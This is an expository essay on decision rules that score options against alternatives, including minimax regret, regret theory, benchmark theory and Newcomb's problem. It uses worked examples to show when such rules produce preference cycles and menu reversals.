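# Regret, benchmarks and ratifiability: decision rules that compare options with their alternatives, and when their preferences run in cycles

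## What it means to score an option against its alternatives

In decision theory, a comparative rule scores an option by how it compares with the other things the agent could have done. Most rules instead give each option a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. Under a comparative rule, the same week by the sea may score well against a week at home and badly against a month in Italy.

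Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules of this kind. Minimax regret minimizes the agent's largest possible regret. Regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, gives large regrets more than proportional weight. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best given the news that the agent has chosen it. Benchmark theory, which Wedgwood set out in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), scores an option by how far it lies above or below some standard, such as the average of the available options, in each way the world might turn out.

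Rules that score an option against its alternatives are attractive because people do judge choices by what they gave up. But some of these rules can lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many theorists consider such a cycle plainly irrational, partly because a trader might profit by selling the agent a series of swaps that ends where it began. Whether a rule can produce cycles depends on how it compares options, and two lines of algebra are enough to show that many of these rules can't.

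### Options, states and expected utility

An option is something the agent can choose, and the menu is the set of options on offer. A state is a way the world might be that the agent's choice does not causally affect.

States are defined as lying beyond the agent's influence so that options can be safely compared state by state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and wasted effort if he is going to fail it, so he should not study. His argument fails because studying raises the chance of passing, which makes "pass" and "fail" partly his own doing. When the states are beyond the agent's influence, the same pattern of argument is sound. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and there seems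 to be no reason to take a dominated option. For example, a working umbrella dominates a broken one of the same weight, because it is no worse on a dry day and better in the rain.

The stock example of expected utility also involves an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* still treats expected utility as the orthodox standard of rational choice. To score an option, the agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of the state that produces that outcome, and adds the results. In the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probability of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. A walker who leaves it gets wet if it rains, which is worth 0, and otherwise stays dry with free hands, which is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected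 utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

Expected utility depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same as before, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

### Cycles and menus

Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. The clearest violation is a pairwise cycle, in which an agent offered two options at a time chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Expected utility cannot produce such a cycle because it assigns each option a single number and ranks the options by those numbers.

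Menu dependence is a separate complaint. In an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, which Gallow retells in *Escaping the Cycle*, a diner chooses steak over chicken. When the waiter adds that there is also fish, the diner replies, "Oh, in that case, I'll have the chicken." Adding fish has reversed the ranking of steak and chicken, though it has nothing to do with either. The diner violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option permissible to choose from a large menu should remain permissible in any smaller menu that contains it. Since chicken was acceptable when fish was available, it should also have been acceptable when the only other dish was steak. Many writers call this principle "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but that name also covers several other principles, which has caused some confusion.

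One of the two failures can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) has an example that shows this. A delivery robot carrying a thousand cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client will not. The values of the robot's options are as follows.

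| Option | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check the box | 5,001 | −4,999 |

An option's shortfall in a state is the gap between it and the best option available in that state. Suppose the robot picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. Checking falls short by 4,999 in either state, while continuing and going back each fall short by 10,000 in one of them, so the robot checks. Now suppose there is a fourth option, a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing (20,000 or −20,000). This doubles the best result in the one-broken state, which raises the worst shortfall of checking to 14,999. The worst shortfall of continuing is still 10,000. Adding the gamble therefore makes the robot switch from checking to continuing, even though it does not choose the gamble.

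The pairwise choices contain no cycle. Checking beats each of the other three options (by 4,999 to 5,001 twice, and by 14,999 to 15,001 against the gamble), and those three tie with one another. But when all four options are available together, the rule does not follow this pairwise ordering.

A rule can also rank the options within every menu consistently and still produce a pairwise cycle, which appears only when choices from different menus are compared. Take three routes home and three equally likely traffic patterns. Route A is worth 1, 2 and 3 in the three patterns, route B 2, 3 and 1, and route C 3, 1 and 2. If only A and B are open, A falls short by 1 in two patterns and B falls short by 2 in the other, so the smallest-worst-shortfall rule selects A. By the same reasoning it selects B over C and C over A, which completes the cycle. With all three routes open, each has a worst shortfall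 of 2, so the rule ranks them equally.

Proving that a rule ranks the options on each menu transitively does not rule out cycles across menus. For instance, Halpern and Leung's axioms for regret-based rules include transitivity, and the rules satisfy it, but the axiom applies to only one menu at a time.

As Gallow points out, if an agent's pairwise choices among three options form a cycle, each option loses to one of the others when only those two are available. So unless all three are forbidden when offered together, the agent may choose an option from the full menu that it may not choose from a smaller one, which breaches contraction consistency. A breach can also occur without a cycle, as the robot example shows. *Categorize Then Choose* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) reports an experiment in which menu effects accounted for more of people's irrational choices than cycles did.

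Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without looking outside it, to the chooser's aims, values or norms. For example, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. This menu dependence violates contraction consistency, but nobody would call the guest confused. One reply is that the guest's options differ in the two cases, since taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of two. That reply works for the apple, but if defenders of contraction consistency may redescribe options so freely, it is hard to see what choices could violate it.

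Wedgwood sides with Sen for a reason specific to comparative rules. If what matters is how an option compares with the available alternatives, then a menu of two and a menu of three are different situations, and no agent is ever in both at once. Wedgwood does accept that an agent who considers only some of the options on a single menu should rank them as they would if they considered the whole menu. Benchmark theory meets that requirement, because the benchmark stays the same whichever options the agent is considering. This is a fair defence of menu dependence in general, but it does not make every instance palatable, and the robot's change of mind still looks odd.

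### Why subtracting a benchmark usually changes nothing

Most of the obvious comparative rules avoid this problem because they rank options the same way expected utility does.

Write v(X, s) for the value of option X in state s, P(s) for the probability of that state, and b(s) for a benchmark: any number at all, so long as it is the same for every option in that state. It could be the value of the best option, or the worst, or the average. Score each option by its expected distance from the benchmark, summing over the states:

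Score(X) = Σ P(s) × [v(X, s) − b(s)]

Score(X) = Σ P(s) × v(X, s) − Σ P(s) × b(s)

The first sum in the second line is the expected utility of X. The other sum does not depend on X, so it is the same for every option on the menu. Subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount and does not change their order.

The umbrella example illustrates the cancellation. In the rain the best option is worth 5 and the average is 2.5, and in dry weather the best is worth 10 and the average is 7.5.

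| Measure | Option | Rain (0.6) | Dry (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Take | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value | Leave | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Distance from best | Take | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Distance from best | Leave | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Distance from average | Take | +2.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Distance from average | Leave | −2.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

Taking the umbrella wins by exactly 1 on every measure. An agent who minimises expected regret makes the same choices as one who maximises expected utility, an equivalence that Halpern and Leung describe as well known. Wedgwood makes the general point that it does not matter where the benchmark lies when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the choice.

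Wedgwood also offers an analogy that makes the algebra less surprising. Each state is like a group of people, and its probability is like the group's share of the population. A utilitarian choosing between two policies for a fixed population needs to know how much each group would gain or lose by the switch, but not how well off one group is compared with another. Similarly, ranking options by expected utility requires comparing them within each state, but not knowing whether a dry day is better than a wet one.

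Adding an option may shift the benchmark, but it changes every other option's score by the same amount, so adding fish to the menu doesn't change how steak and chicken rank against each other. A rule of this form has all the ordering properties of expected utility, so a comparative rule that produces cycles must depart from this form in some way.

### How a comparative rule can depart from expected utility

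A rule that uses one benchmark per state can depart from expected utility in three ways. It can score an option by its worst state alone instead of averaging over the states. It can weight large differences from the benchmark more than proportionally. Or it can let the probabilities of the states depend on which option the agent is considering.

A small change to the umbrella example shows the effect of considering only the worst state. If the value of a dry walk with free hands rises from 10 to 12, taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4.8, but its worst shortfall is now 7, against 5 for leaving it. A walker who cares only about the worst shortfall therefore leaves the umbrella at home. Other rules fall between maximizing expected utility and minimizing the worst shortfall. Halpern and Leung discuss one for agents who consider a set of probability assignments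 and minimize the worst expected shortfall under any of them. This amounts to maximizing expected utility if the set contains a single assignment, and to minimizing the worst shortfall if it contains every possible assignment.

The same numbers illustrate disproportionate weighting. If the walker squares each shortfall before averaging, taking the umbrella scores 0.4 × 49 = 19.6 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 25 = 15. Lower scores are better, so leaving it wins again. The cancellation fails because the square of v − b contains the term −2vb, which multiplies the option's value by the benchmark, so the score can't be split into one part that depends only on the option and another that depends only on the benchmark.

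The list of three depends on the benchmark being common to all the options. *Expected comparative utility theory* (Robert 2023) instead measures each option against the best alternative to it in each state. The best option in a state is compared with the second-best, and every other option is compared with the best. This rule agrees with expected utility when there are two options, but may not when there are more, even with fixed probabilities and proportional differences. In one of Robert's examples, option a is worth 1,000 in a state with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise, while option b is worth 0 and 2. Option a wins narrowly. Adding option c, worth 900 and 0, reverses the ranking of a and b, even though a beats c in both states. In the rare state, a's lead over the next-best option falls from 1,000 to 100, which lowers a's score to −0.899, and b wins with −0.001.

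Robert accepts the result and suggests that agents ignore outcomes of negligible probability, which would stop anyone from creating such decoys. But another of Robert's examples has the same kind of reversal with two equally likely states, so the suggestion doesn't help there because neither state has negligible probability. Minimax regret and benchmark theory both use a common benchmark in each state, so this complication does not affect them.

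### Newcomb's problem and probabilities that depend on the option

The probability of a state can depend on an option even when the option has no effect on the state. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent's choice is excellent evidence of what is in the opaque box, though it cannot change the contents.

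Evidential decision theory evaluates each option using the probabilities of the states conditional on the agent choosing that option. With a near-perfect predictor, taking one box is worth about $1,000,000 and taking both about $1,000, so the agent should take one. Causal decision theory uses the agent's present probabilities, which are the same for every option. If the million is there with probability p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. Taking one box is therefore dominated, so the agent should take both. In everyday cases like the umbrella, where the choice is no evidence about the weather, the two theories agree.

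In a dispute that has lasted over fifty years, the main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that the set-up rewards irrationality and that the richer agents could still have had $1,000 more. Gallow supports the causal side with a smaller version. Box L holds $100 and box M $110 if a 90 per cent reliable predictor foresaw L; if it foresaw M, L is empty and M holds $10. The agent may take only one. Evidentially, L is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and M is worth 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, though M always contains $10 more. Suppose the agent is playing on behalf of an orphan, who can see into the boxes and offers to describe them. Whatever he reports, an evidential agent who listened would switch to M, which it currently values at 20. It would rather give up $60 of the orphan's money to keep him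 quiet and take L, since 90 − 60 is still 30, and that is hard to defend as a way of looking after him.

In the small version, suppose the benchmark is the average of the two boxes, which is 105 if the predictor foresaw L and 5 if it foresaw M. With one fixed set of probabilities, the expected benchmark would be the same for both options and would cancel when we compared them. With evidential probabilities, it is 95 for L and 15 for M, so L scores 90 − 95 = −5 and M scores 20 − 15 = +5. Subtracting the benchmark therefore reverses the evidential ranking, which put L first.

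Here the comparative rule reaches the causal answer using evidential probabilities. Wedgwood notes that with two options it always does so if one dominates the other. The rule can differ from causal decision theory only where neither option dominates and the choice is evidence about the state.

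## Minimax regret: keeping the largest shortfall small

The cupcake robot, which judged each option by its largest shortfall, was following minimax regret. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for agents who can list the possible states but cannot say how probable they are. Textbooks often credit the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans as well. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage avoided the word "regret" because he thought it was "charged with emotion" and could suggest that the agent eventually learns what it missed, which often doesn't happen.

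To apply the rule, the agent works out each option's shortfall in every state, notes the largest, and chooses the option for which this number is smallest. With v(X, s) for the value of option X in state s, as before, and M for the menu, the largest shortfall of X is:

max over s of [ (max over Y in M of v(Y, s)) − v(X, s) ]

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls the resulting choice "uniformly nearest to optimal". No other available choice guarantees a smaller shortfall from the best the agent could have done, whatever the state turns out to be.

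Take three options and three states. The best payoffs in the three states are 10, 14 and 8.

| Option | Payoffs | Worst payoff | Shortfalls | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 8 |
| B | 4, 14, 4 | 4 | 6, 0, 4 | 6 |
| C | 8, 9, 8 | 8 | 2, 5, 0 | 5 |

A minimax regret agent chooses C.

### Shortfalls and absolute payoffs

The obvious rival is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald championed. A maximin agent considers only absolute payoffs and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Here that is also C, but adding a bonus can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent will receive an extra 10 in state 3 whatever it chooses. A now pays 10 in every state, while the worst payoffs of B and C are still 4 and 8, so a maximin agent switches to A. A minimax regret agent stays with C, because the bonus raises every payoff in state 3 equally and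 leaves the shortfalls unchanged. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this property bonus invariance.

One practical reason for planners to use minimax regret is that they can ignore costs their choice doesn't affect. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, discuss how much electricity generation Britain should build. Some scenarios include the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which is hard to estimate and doesn't depend on how much generation anyone builds. A maximin planner's decision can depend on that cost, while a minimax regret planner can leave it out.

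Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 either way. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and +1 if it is sound. A maximin agent throws the ladder away however many tests it passes, because any policy that might lead to climbing a defective ladder has a worst case below −1.

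Suppose, though, that a test of the ladder is right nine times in ten. If the ladder is defective, following the test does worse than throwing the ladder away by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average. If the ladder is sound, following the test does worse than using the ladder by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average. A minimax regret agent follows the test, because its largest expected shortfall is 0.9, compared with 2 for always throwing the ladder away and 9 for always using it.

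The same thing happens in medicine. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski considers a planner choosing between a standard treatment with a known success rate and a new one that has been tested in a trial. If the new treatment might be worse, a maximin planner sticks with the standard one whatever the trial shows. A minimax regret planner who starts by treating every success rate for the new treatment as possible comes close to adopting whichever treatment has the better record.

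Because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, it can ignore what people know about which outcome is likely. Savage imagined a five-dollar, even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and declining it each have a largest shortfall of five dollars, so under Savage's version of the rule, which allows randomising, the agent should toss a fair coin to decide, though hardly anyone in 1954 would have been unsure which side to take. Savage concluded that the rule is reasonable mainly when the largest shortfall it allows is small compared with what the other serious options risk. Anderson and Zachary add that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios, since a few extreme ones can determine the answer.

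### The cycle and the reversal

The best available payoffs depend on the menu, so the agent has to recalculate the shortfalls whenever the menu changes.

| Menu | Best payoffs | Largest shortfalls | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10, 14, 4 | A 4, B 6 | A |
| B and C | 8, 14, 8 | B 4, C 5 | B |
| A and C | 10, 10, 8 | A 8, C 2 | C |
| All three | 10, 14, 8 | A 8, B 6, C 5 | C |

The first three rows form a pairwise cycle. The table also shows a menu reversal. The agent chooses C from the full menu but switches to B if A is removed, even though it had rejected A.

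The reversal comes from state 1. With A on the menu, the best payoff in that state is 10, so B falls short by 6. Without A, the best payoff is C's 8, so B falls short by only 4. Removing A also lowers C's shortfall in state 1 from 2 to 0, but C's largest shortfall is still the 5 in state 2. A affects the choice between B and C only if it pays more than 9 in state 1. Below that, B's largest shortfall stays under 5 and the agent chooses B with or without A.

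The choice therefore depends on the order in which the agent compares the options. An agent who compares all three at once picks C, but if she first drops the worst one, which seems a harmless way to make a shortlist, she picks B from the remaining two.

Randomising doesn't remove the cycle. If the agent may choose with a weighted coin, it minimises its largest expected shortfall by choosing A over B with a 60 per cent chance, B over C with about a 56 per cent chance, and C over A with an 80 per cent chance.

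Anderson and Zachary prove that somebody can exploit the menu effect to make a minimax regret agent choose any option that is strictly the best in at least one state, by adding a suitable decoy. In the example, adding a decoy D with payoffs of 20, 0 and 0 raises the best payoff in state 1 to 20. The largest shortfalls become 10 for A, 16 for B, 12 for C and 14 for D, so the agent now chooses A, which it previously ranked last of the three.

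A firm bidding for a public contract could do this with a decoy, a second bid that it doesn't expect to win. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network projects to start. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner using minimax regret who removes a rejected project from the list should switch from building one of the remaining projects to building two, even though the projects' costs are independent. The decoy proof fails if the planner compares options with the median payoff in each state instead of the best, because one extreme bid has less effect on the median.

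### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that a rule with such reversals cannot be identifying the best option. If B is better than C, adding A might make A the best of the three, but it cannot make C better than B. Maskin, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance*, restates part of Chernoff's postulate as requiring that an option chosen from a smaller menu can be rejected from a larger one only if the agent chooses one of the added options. In the example, adding A makes the agent switch from B to C, which was already on the menu. Savage compared this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, learns that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck instead.

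Savage conceded the point but denied that it was fatal. He said that nobody claims minimax regret picks out the best option, and that it is a rule of thumb for when the agent cannot make "best" precise. An agent who could rank all options consistently, while also respecting dominance and related principles, would in effect already have probabilities and could maximise expected utility. This seems a fair defence of minimax regret as a rule of thumb, but it is much less help to anyone who wants a theory of rational preference.

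### Which axiom to give up

The mathematician John Milnor began the systematic comparison of such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951, printed in a collection in 1954), which compared them by which axioms they satisfy. One axiom, row adjunction, says that when a new option joins the menu, the agent may switch to it but must not switch from one old option to another. Minimax regret satisfies bonus invariance but violates row adjunction, while maximin does the opposite.

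Later writers looked for axioms that lead to regret-based rules. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gave axioms for agents who anticipate regret. His model allows menu dependence, which he calls "opportunity dependence". A special case of his model is the rule described earlier for agents who consider a set of probability assignments. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought the competing treatments into one framework.

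Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms in Stoye's characterisation of minimax regret. Stoye gives up full independence of irrelevant alternatives but keeps it in two restricted settings. When each option's payoff is the same in every state, adding another such option cannot change the choice among the old ones. Adding an option also cannot change that choice if, in every state, some option already on the menu pays at least as much as the new one. The second condition doesn't apply to the example, because A is strictly best in state 1. If A paid only 8 there, the condition would apply, and the agent would choose B whether or not A was available.

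This second condition also limits what a manipulator can do. Shoppers often favour a product more when the shop displays a clearly inferior version beside it, which psychologists call the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this trick doesn't work on a minimax regret agent, because a dominated option is never strictly the best. A decoy can change the agent's choice only if it is strictly the best option in some state, as D is.

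Stoye also keeps an axiom called "independence", which is about chance, not menus. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives the option it chose or a fixed prize that doesn't depend on its choice. The axiom requires the agent to choose as it would without the coin. A minimax regret agent does so, because the coin halves every shortfall, but a maximin agent may change its choice. If the prize pays 10 in state 3 and nothing otherwise, choosing A is worth 5 in every state and choosing C is worth only 4 in state 1, so the maximin agent switches from C to A.

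Halpern and Leung compare the axioms behind the different rules. Expected utility satisfies independence and ranks options the same way whatever the menu. Maximin's ranking is also fixed, but it violates independence. Minimax regret satisfies independence but can rank two options differently when the menu changes.

Anderson and Zachary prove that no other way of combining shortfalls avoids menu dependence unless it is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Their result applies when there are at least three options and the rule scores each by a continuous function of its shortfalls, with larger shortfalls never improving the score. Changing the payoffs of a third option can raise the shortfalls of the other two by the same amount in some state. If the ranking of those two must not depend on the third, adding equal amounts to their shortfalls must never reverse it. Only a weighted sum of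 the shortfalls ranks options this way, and the weights can serve as probabilities. Minimising that sum is the same as maximising expected utility, because the benchmark common to all the options cancels out.

An ordinary preference order can't represent this rule, because it is a single ranking that determines the agent's choice from every menu, and no ranking can contain the cycle in the example. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, therefore use a choice function, which takes each menu and returns the options the agent may choose from it. Here the function returns A for the menu {A, B}, B for {B, C}, and C for both {A, C} and {A, B, C}.

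Menus also change as time passes and options expire, so an agent of this kind may be unable to stick to a plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps Stoye's independence axiom and his condition on never-best options, and adds axioms to obtain a version of minimax regret that is consistent over time.

### Is the menu relevant information?

Defenders of minimax regret reply that A is not irrelevant. Manski argues that context can matter to a choice, and that the rule's violation of Chernoff's axiom is not a sound reason to dismiss it.

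Context matters when the menu provides evidence. A diner who sees fresh oysters on the menu may infer that the kitchen is good and order the sole instead of the omelette. But the agent in our example knows every payoff from the start, and the presence of A gives it no evidence about which state it is in.

The defence must therefore be that A changes what the agent stands to miss. In state 1, an agent who chooses B misses a payoff of 10 if A is available, and only 8 if it isn't. But when A is available, an agent who chooses C misses the same 10. Whether or not A is available, C is better than B by 4 in states 1 and 3, and B is better than C by 5 in state 2. The extra 2 that A would have yielded in state 1 is lost under either option. If the agent cares only about its payoff, it is hard to see why this shared loss should decide between B and C.

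The defence is stronger for an official who expects an inquiry. Its members may well ask why the official got 4 when 10 was available, so the official has a reason to care whether A was available. But then the table should include the harm from a hostile inquiry, and choosing B when A is available has a different outcome from choosing B when it isn't, as with the polite guest's last apple.

In a better case from Savage, a banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available, and compromises on duck. To see how this could be sensible, suppose the three states in the example are the firm opinions of three committee members. With all three options available, C requires nobody to give up more than 5 in their own opinion, while B requires the first member to give up 6. Without A, the first member gives up only 4 under B, while the second still gives up 5 under C.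 The committee can then switch to B to keep the largest grievance as small as possible, without anyone having been confused. A was relevant because it gave the first member a stronger complaint against B. A single agent who is unsure of the state has no members to placate, so the committee's justification does not obviously apply to it.

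## Regret theory: weighting large differences more heavily

A minimax regret agent ignores probabilities and judges each option by its worst shortfall. Regret theory, which Bell and, independently, Loomes and Sugden published in 1982, counts every state and weights it by its probability. The agent takes two options and considers, for each state, how it would feel to get what one pays and miss what the other pays. It prefers X to Y when

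Σ P(s) × ψ(v(X, s), v(Y, s)) > 0

The function ψ (the Greek letter psi) measures that feeling. *Regret in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2018) defines ψ(x, y) so that it rises with x, the payoff the agent gets, and falls with y, the payoff it misses. The function also satisfies ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so the elation of getting 30 when the alternative was 10 exactly balances the regret of getting 10 when the alternative was 30. It follows that ψ(x, x) = 0, so a state in which both options pay the same does not affect the comparison.

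If ψ(x, y) is simply x − y, the sum is the expected value of X minus the expected value of Y, and regret theory agrees with expected utility. What makes the theory different is a further assumption called regret aversion. For any payoffs x > y > z,

ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

One large miss causes more regret than two smaller misses that add up to it. Squaring each difference and keeping its sign is an easy way to get this property. The gap between 30 and 10 then counts for 400, while the gaps between 30 and 20 and between 20 and 10 count for 100 each.

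Bikhchandani and Segal find regret aversion convincing for small sums but doubt that it holds for large ones. Someone might not care about missing out on $4 but still mind missing out on $8. But almost everyone would mind missing out on $4,000, so it is less clear that missing out on $8,000 must hurt more than twice as much.

### The Allais paradox

Loomes, Sugden and Bell wanted to explain choices that expected utility theory cannot. The best known come from a 1953 puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais, which asks people to make two choices.

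| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No expected utility maximiser would do this, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each. Removing it lowers both expected utilities by the same amount, so it can't change which is higher.

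Regret gives a natural explanation. Someone who turns down a certain $1 million and ends up with nothing knows that the gamble cost them $1 million. In the second choice, someone who tries for $5 million and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway.

The formula confirms this. Suppose the agent assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 10 to $1 million and 13 to $5 million, and squares the differences. In the first choice, the certain million is better by 10 with probability 0.01, which contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 in its favor. The gamble is better by 3 with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in its favor. The agent therefore takes the certain million, although the gamble has the higher expected utility, 10.2 against 10.

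For the second choice, suppose that separate draws decide what each option pays. The options then differ in three ways.

| Safer option pays | Riskier option pays | Probability | Squared difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | 0.089 | 169 | 15.04 for the riskier |
| $1 million | $5 million | 0.011 | 9 | 0.10 for the riskier |
| $1 million | Nothing | 0.099 | 100 | 9.90 for the safer |

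The riskier option wins by 15.14 to 9.90, so the agent makes the same pair of choices as most people.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, prove that this explanation requires regret aversion. With independent draws, an agent can make the popular pair of choices only if the gap between nothing and $5 million counts for more than the gaps from nothing to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million combined. With squared differences, the first million must also be worth between about 3.2 and 18 times as much to the agent as the next four. Below that range the agent takes the riskier option both times, and above it the safer one.

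Regret theory also aims to explain preference reversals. Bikhchandani and Segal compare a bet that pays $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1 with one that pays $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. People tend to choose the first bet but set a higher selling price on the second. If each price is worth as much to them as the bet it replaces, their preferences form a cycle. Regret theory can reproduce this cycle because it values bets only in pairs, whereas a theory that gives each bet a single value cannot.

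### A cycle among three equal gambles

Take three equally likely states and three options that pay the same prizes in a different order.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each option pays 30, 20 or 10, each with a probability of one third. An expected utility maximiser is therefore indifferent between them, but an agent who squares the differences in payoff and keeps their signs is not.

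| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | −100 | +400 | −100 | +200 |
| C against B | −100 | −100 | +400 | +200 |
| A against C | +400 | −100 | −100 | +200 |

Each state has a probability of one third, so dividing each total by three gives about 67. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. In every pair, the preferred option is slightly worse in two states and much better in the third, and the large advantage outweighs the two small disadvantages.

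The squares are only an example. For any ψ, the score of B against A is ψ(30, 10) − ψ(30, 20) − ψ(20, 10), and the other two comparisons give the same expression. Regret aversion is the assumption that this expression is positive, so a regret-averse agent has a cycle for any three different prizes arranged in this way.

Reversing the inequality in the definition of regret aversion would only reverse the cycle. To avoid cycles of this kind, ψ(x, z) must equal ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) for all prizes. If we then fix a prize z and define u(x) as ψ(x, z), it follows that ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so the agent is maximising expected utility. Bikhchandani and Segal argued that the same holds for more general ways of combining regrets, but Chang and Liu later found counterexamples to one of the propositions involved (*Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, 2024).

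The cycles also cannot be confined to a few odd gambles. Suppose that the agent has a 0.99 probability of getting a fixed sum whichever option it chooses, and that otherwise the three states above determine its prize. The fixed sum contributes ψ(x, x) = 0 to every comparison, so each total shrinks to a hundredth of its earlier value but stays positive. Bikhchandani and Segal use this to prove that, under the 1982 formula, an agent with one cycle has cycles arbitrarily close to every gamble. Someone who cycles over prizes of $10, $20 and $30 must also cycle over three nearly identical insurance policies that differ by those sums in a few rare events. Cycles are therefore hard to dismiss as a quirk of small laboratory bets. Bikhchandani and Segal avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting the agent combine regrets in some way other than a probability-weighted sum.

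### Choosing what is more likely to turn out better

Suppose the agent ignores the size of the differences and picks the option that is more likely to turn out better. In the formula, ψ is +1 for a better payoff, −1 for a worse one and 0 for a tie. This departs slightly from the 1982 theory, because ψ no longer rises with every increase in the payoff.

On the same three options, this agent prefers A to B because A pays more in states 1 and 3, B to C because B pays more in states 1 and 2, and C to A because C pays more in states 2 and 3. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the regret-averse agent's, because two small advantages now outweigh one large disadvantage.

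Both agents belong to a family of agents that raise each difference to a power k and keep its sign. For any agent in this family, B's total against A is 20^k − 2 × 10^k.

| Power k | B's total against A | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the sign counts) | −1 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| 1 (proportional) | 0 | Indifferent |
| 2 (squared) | +200 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| 3 (cubed) | +6,000 | B over A, C over B, A over C |

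Only proportional weighting avoids a cycle. As k grows, the largest difference increasingly determines the comparison by itself, so the agent's choices between two options approach those of minimax regret. This is why minimax regret also produced a cycle for the three routes home, whose travel values had the same rotating pattern.

Blavatskyy's *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* gives axioms for the more-likely-to-be-better rule and presents it as a shortcut that people use when two gambles have similar expected values. When the expected values are not similar, the rule can be absurd. For example, an agent who follows it is indifferent between $20 for certain and a coin toss between $10 and $1 million, because each option has a 50% chance of turning out better than the other.

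The rule can produce cycles even when the options' payoffs are independent of one another. Suppose a buyer is choosing between steel bars from three suppliers, D, E and F, whose strengths are independent. D's bars hold 4 tonnes in 60 per cent of cases and 1 tonne otherwise. E's always hold 3 tonnes. F's hold 5 tonnes in 40 per cent of cases and 2 tonnes otherwise. A bar from D is stronger than one from E with probability 0.6, and a bar from E is stronger than one from F with probability 0.6. But a bar from F is stronger than one from D with probability 0.64, because it is stronger whenever it holds 5 tonnes, and also when it holds 2 and D's holds 1.

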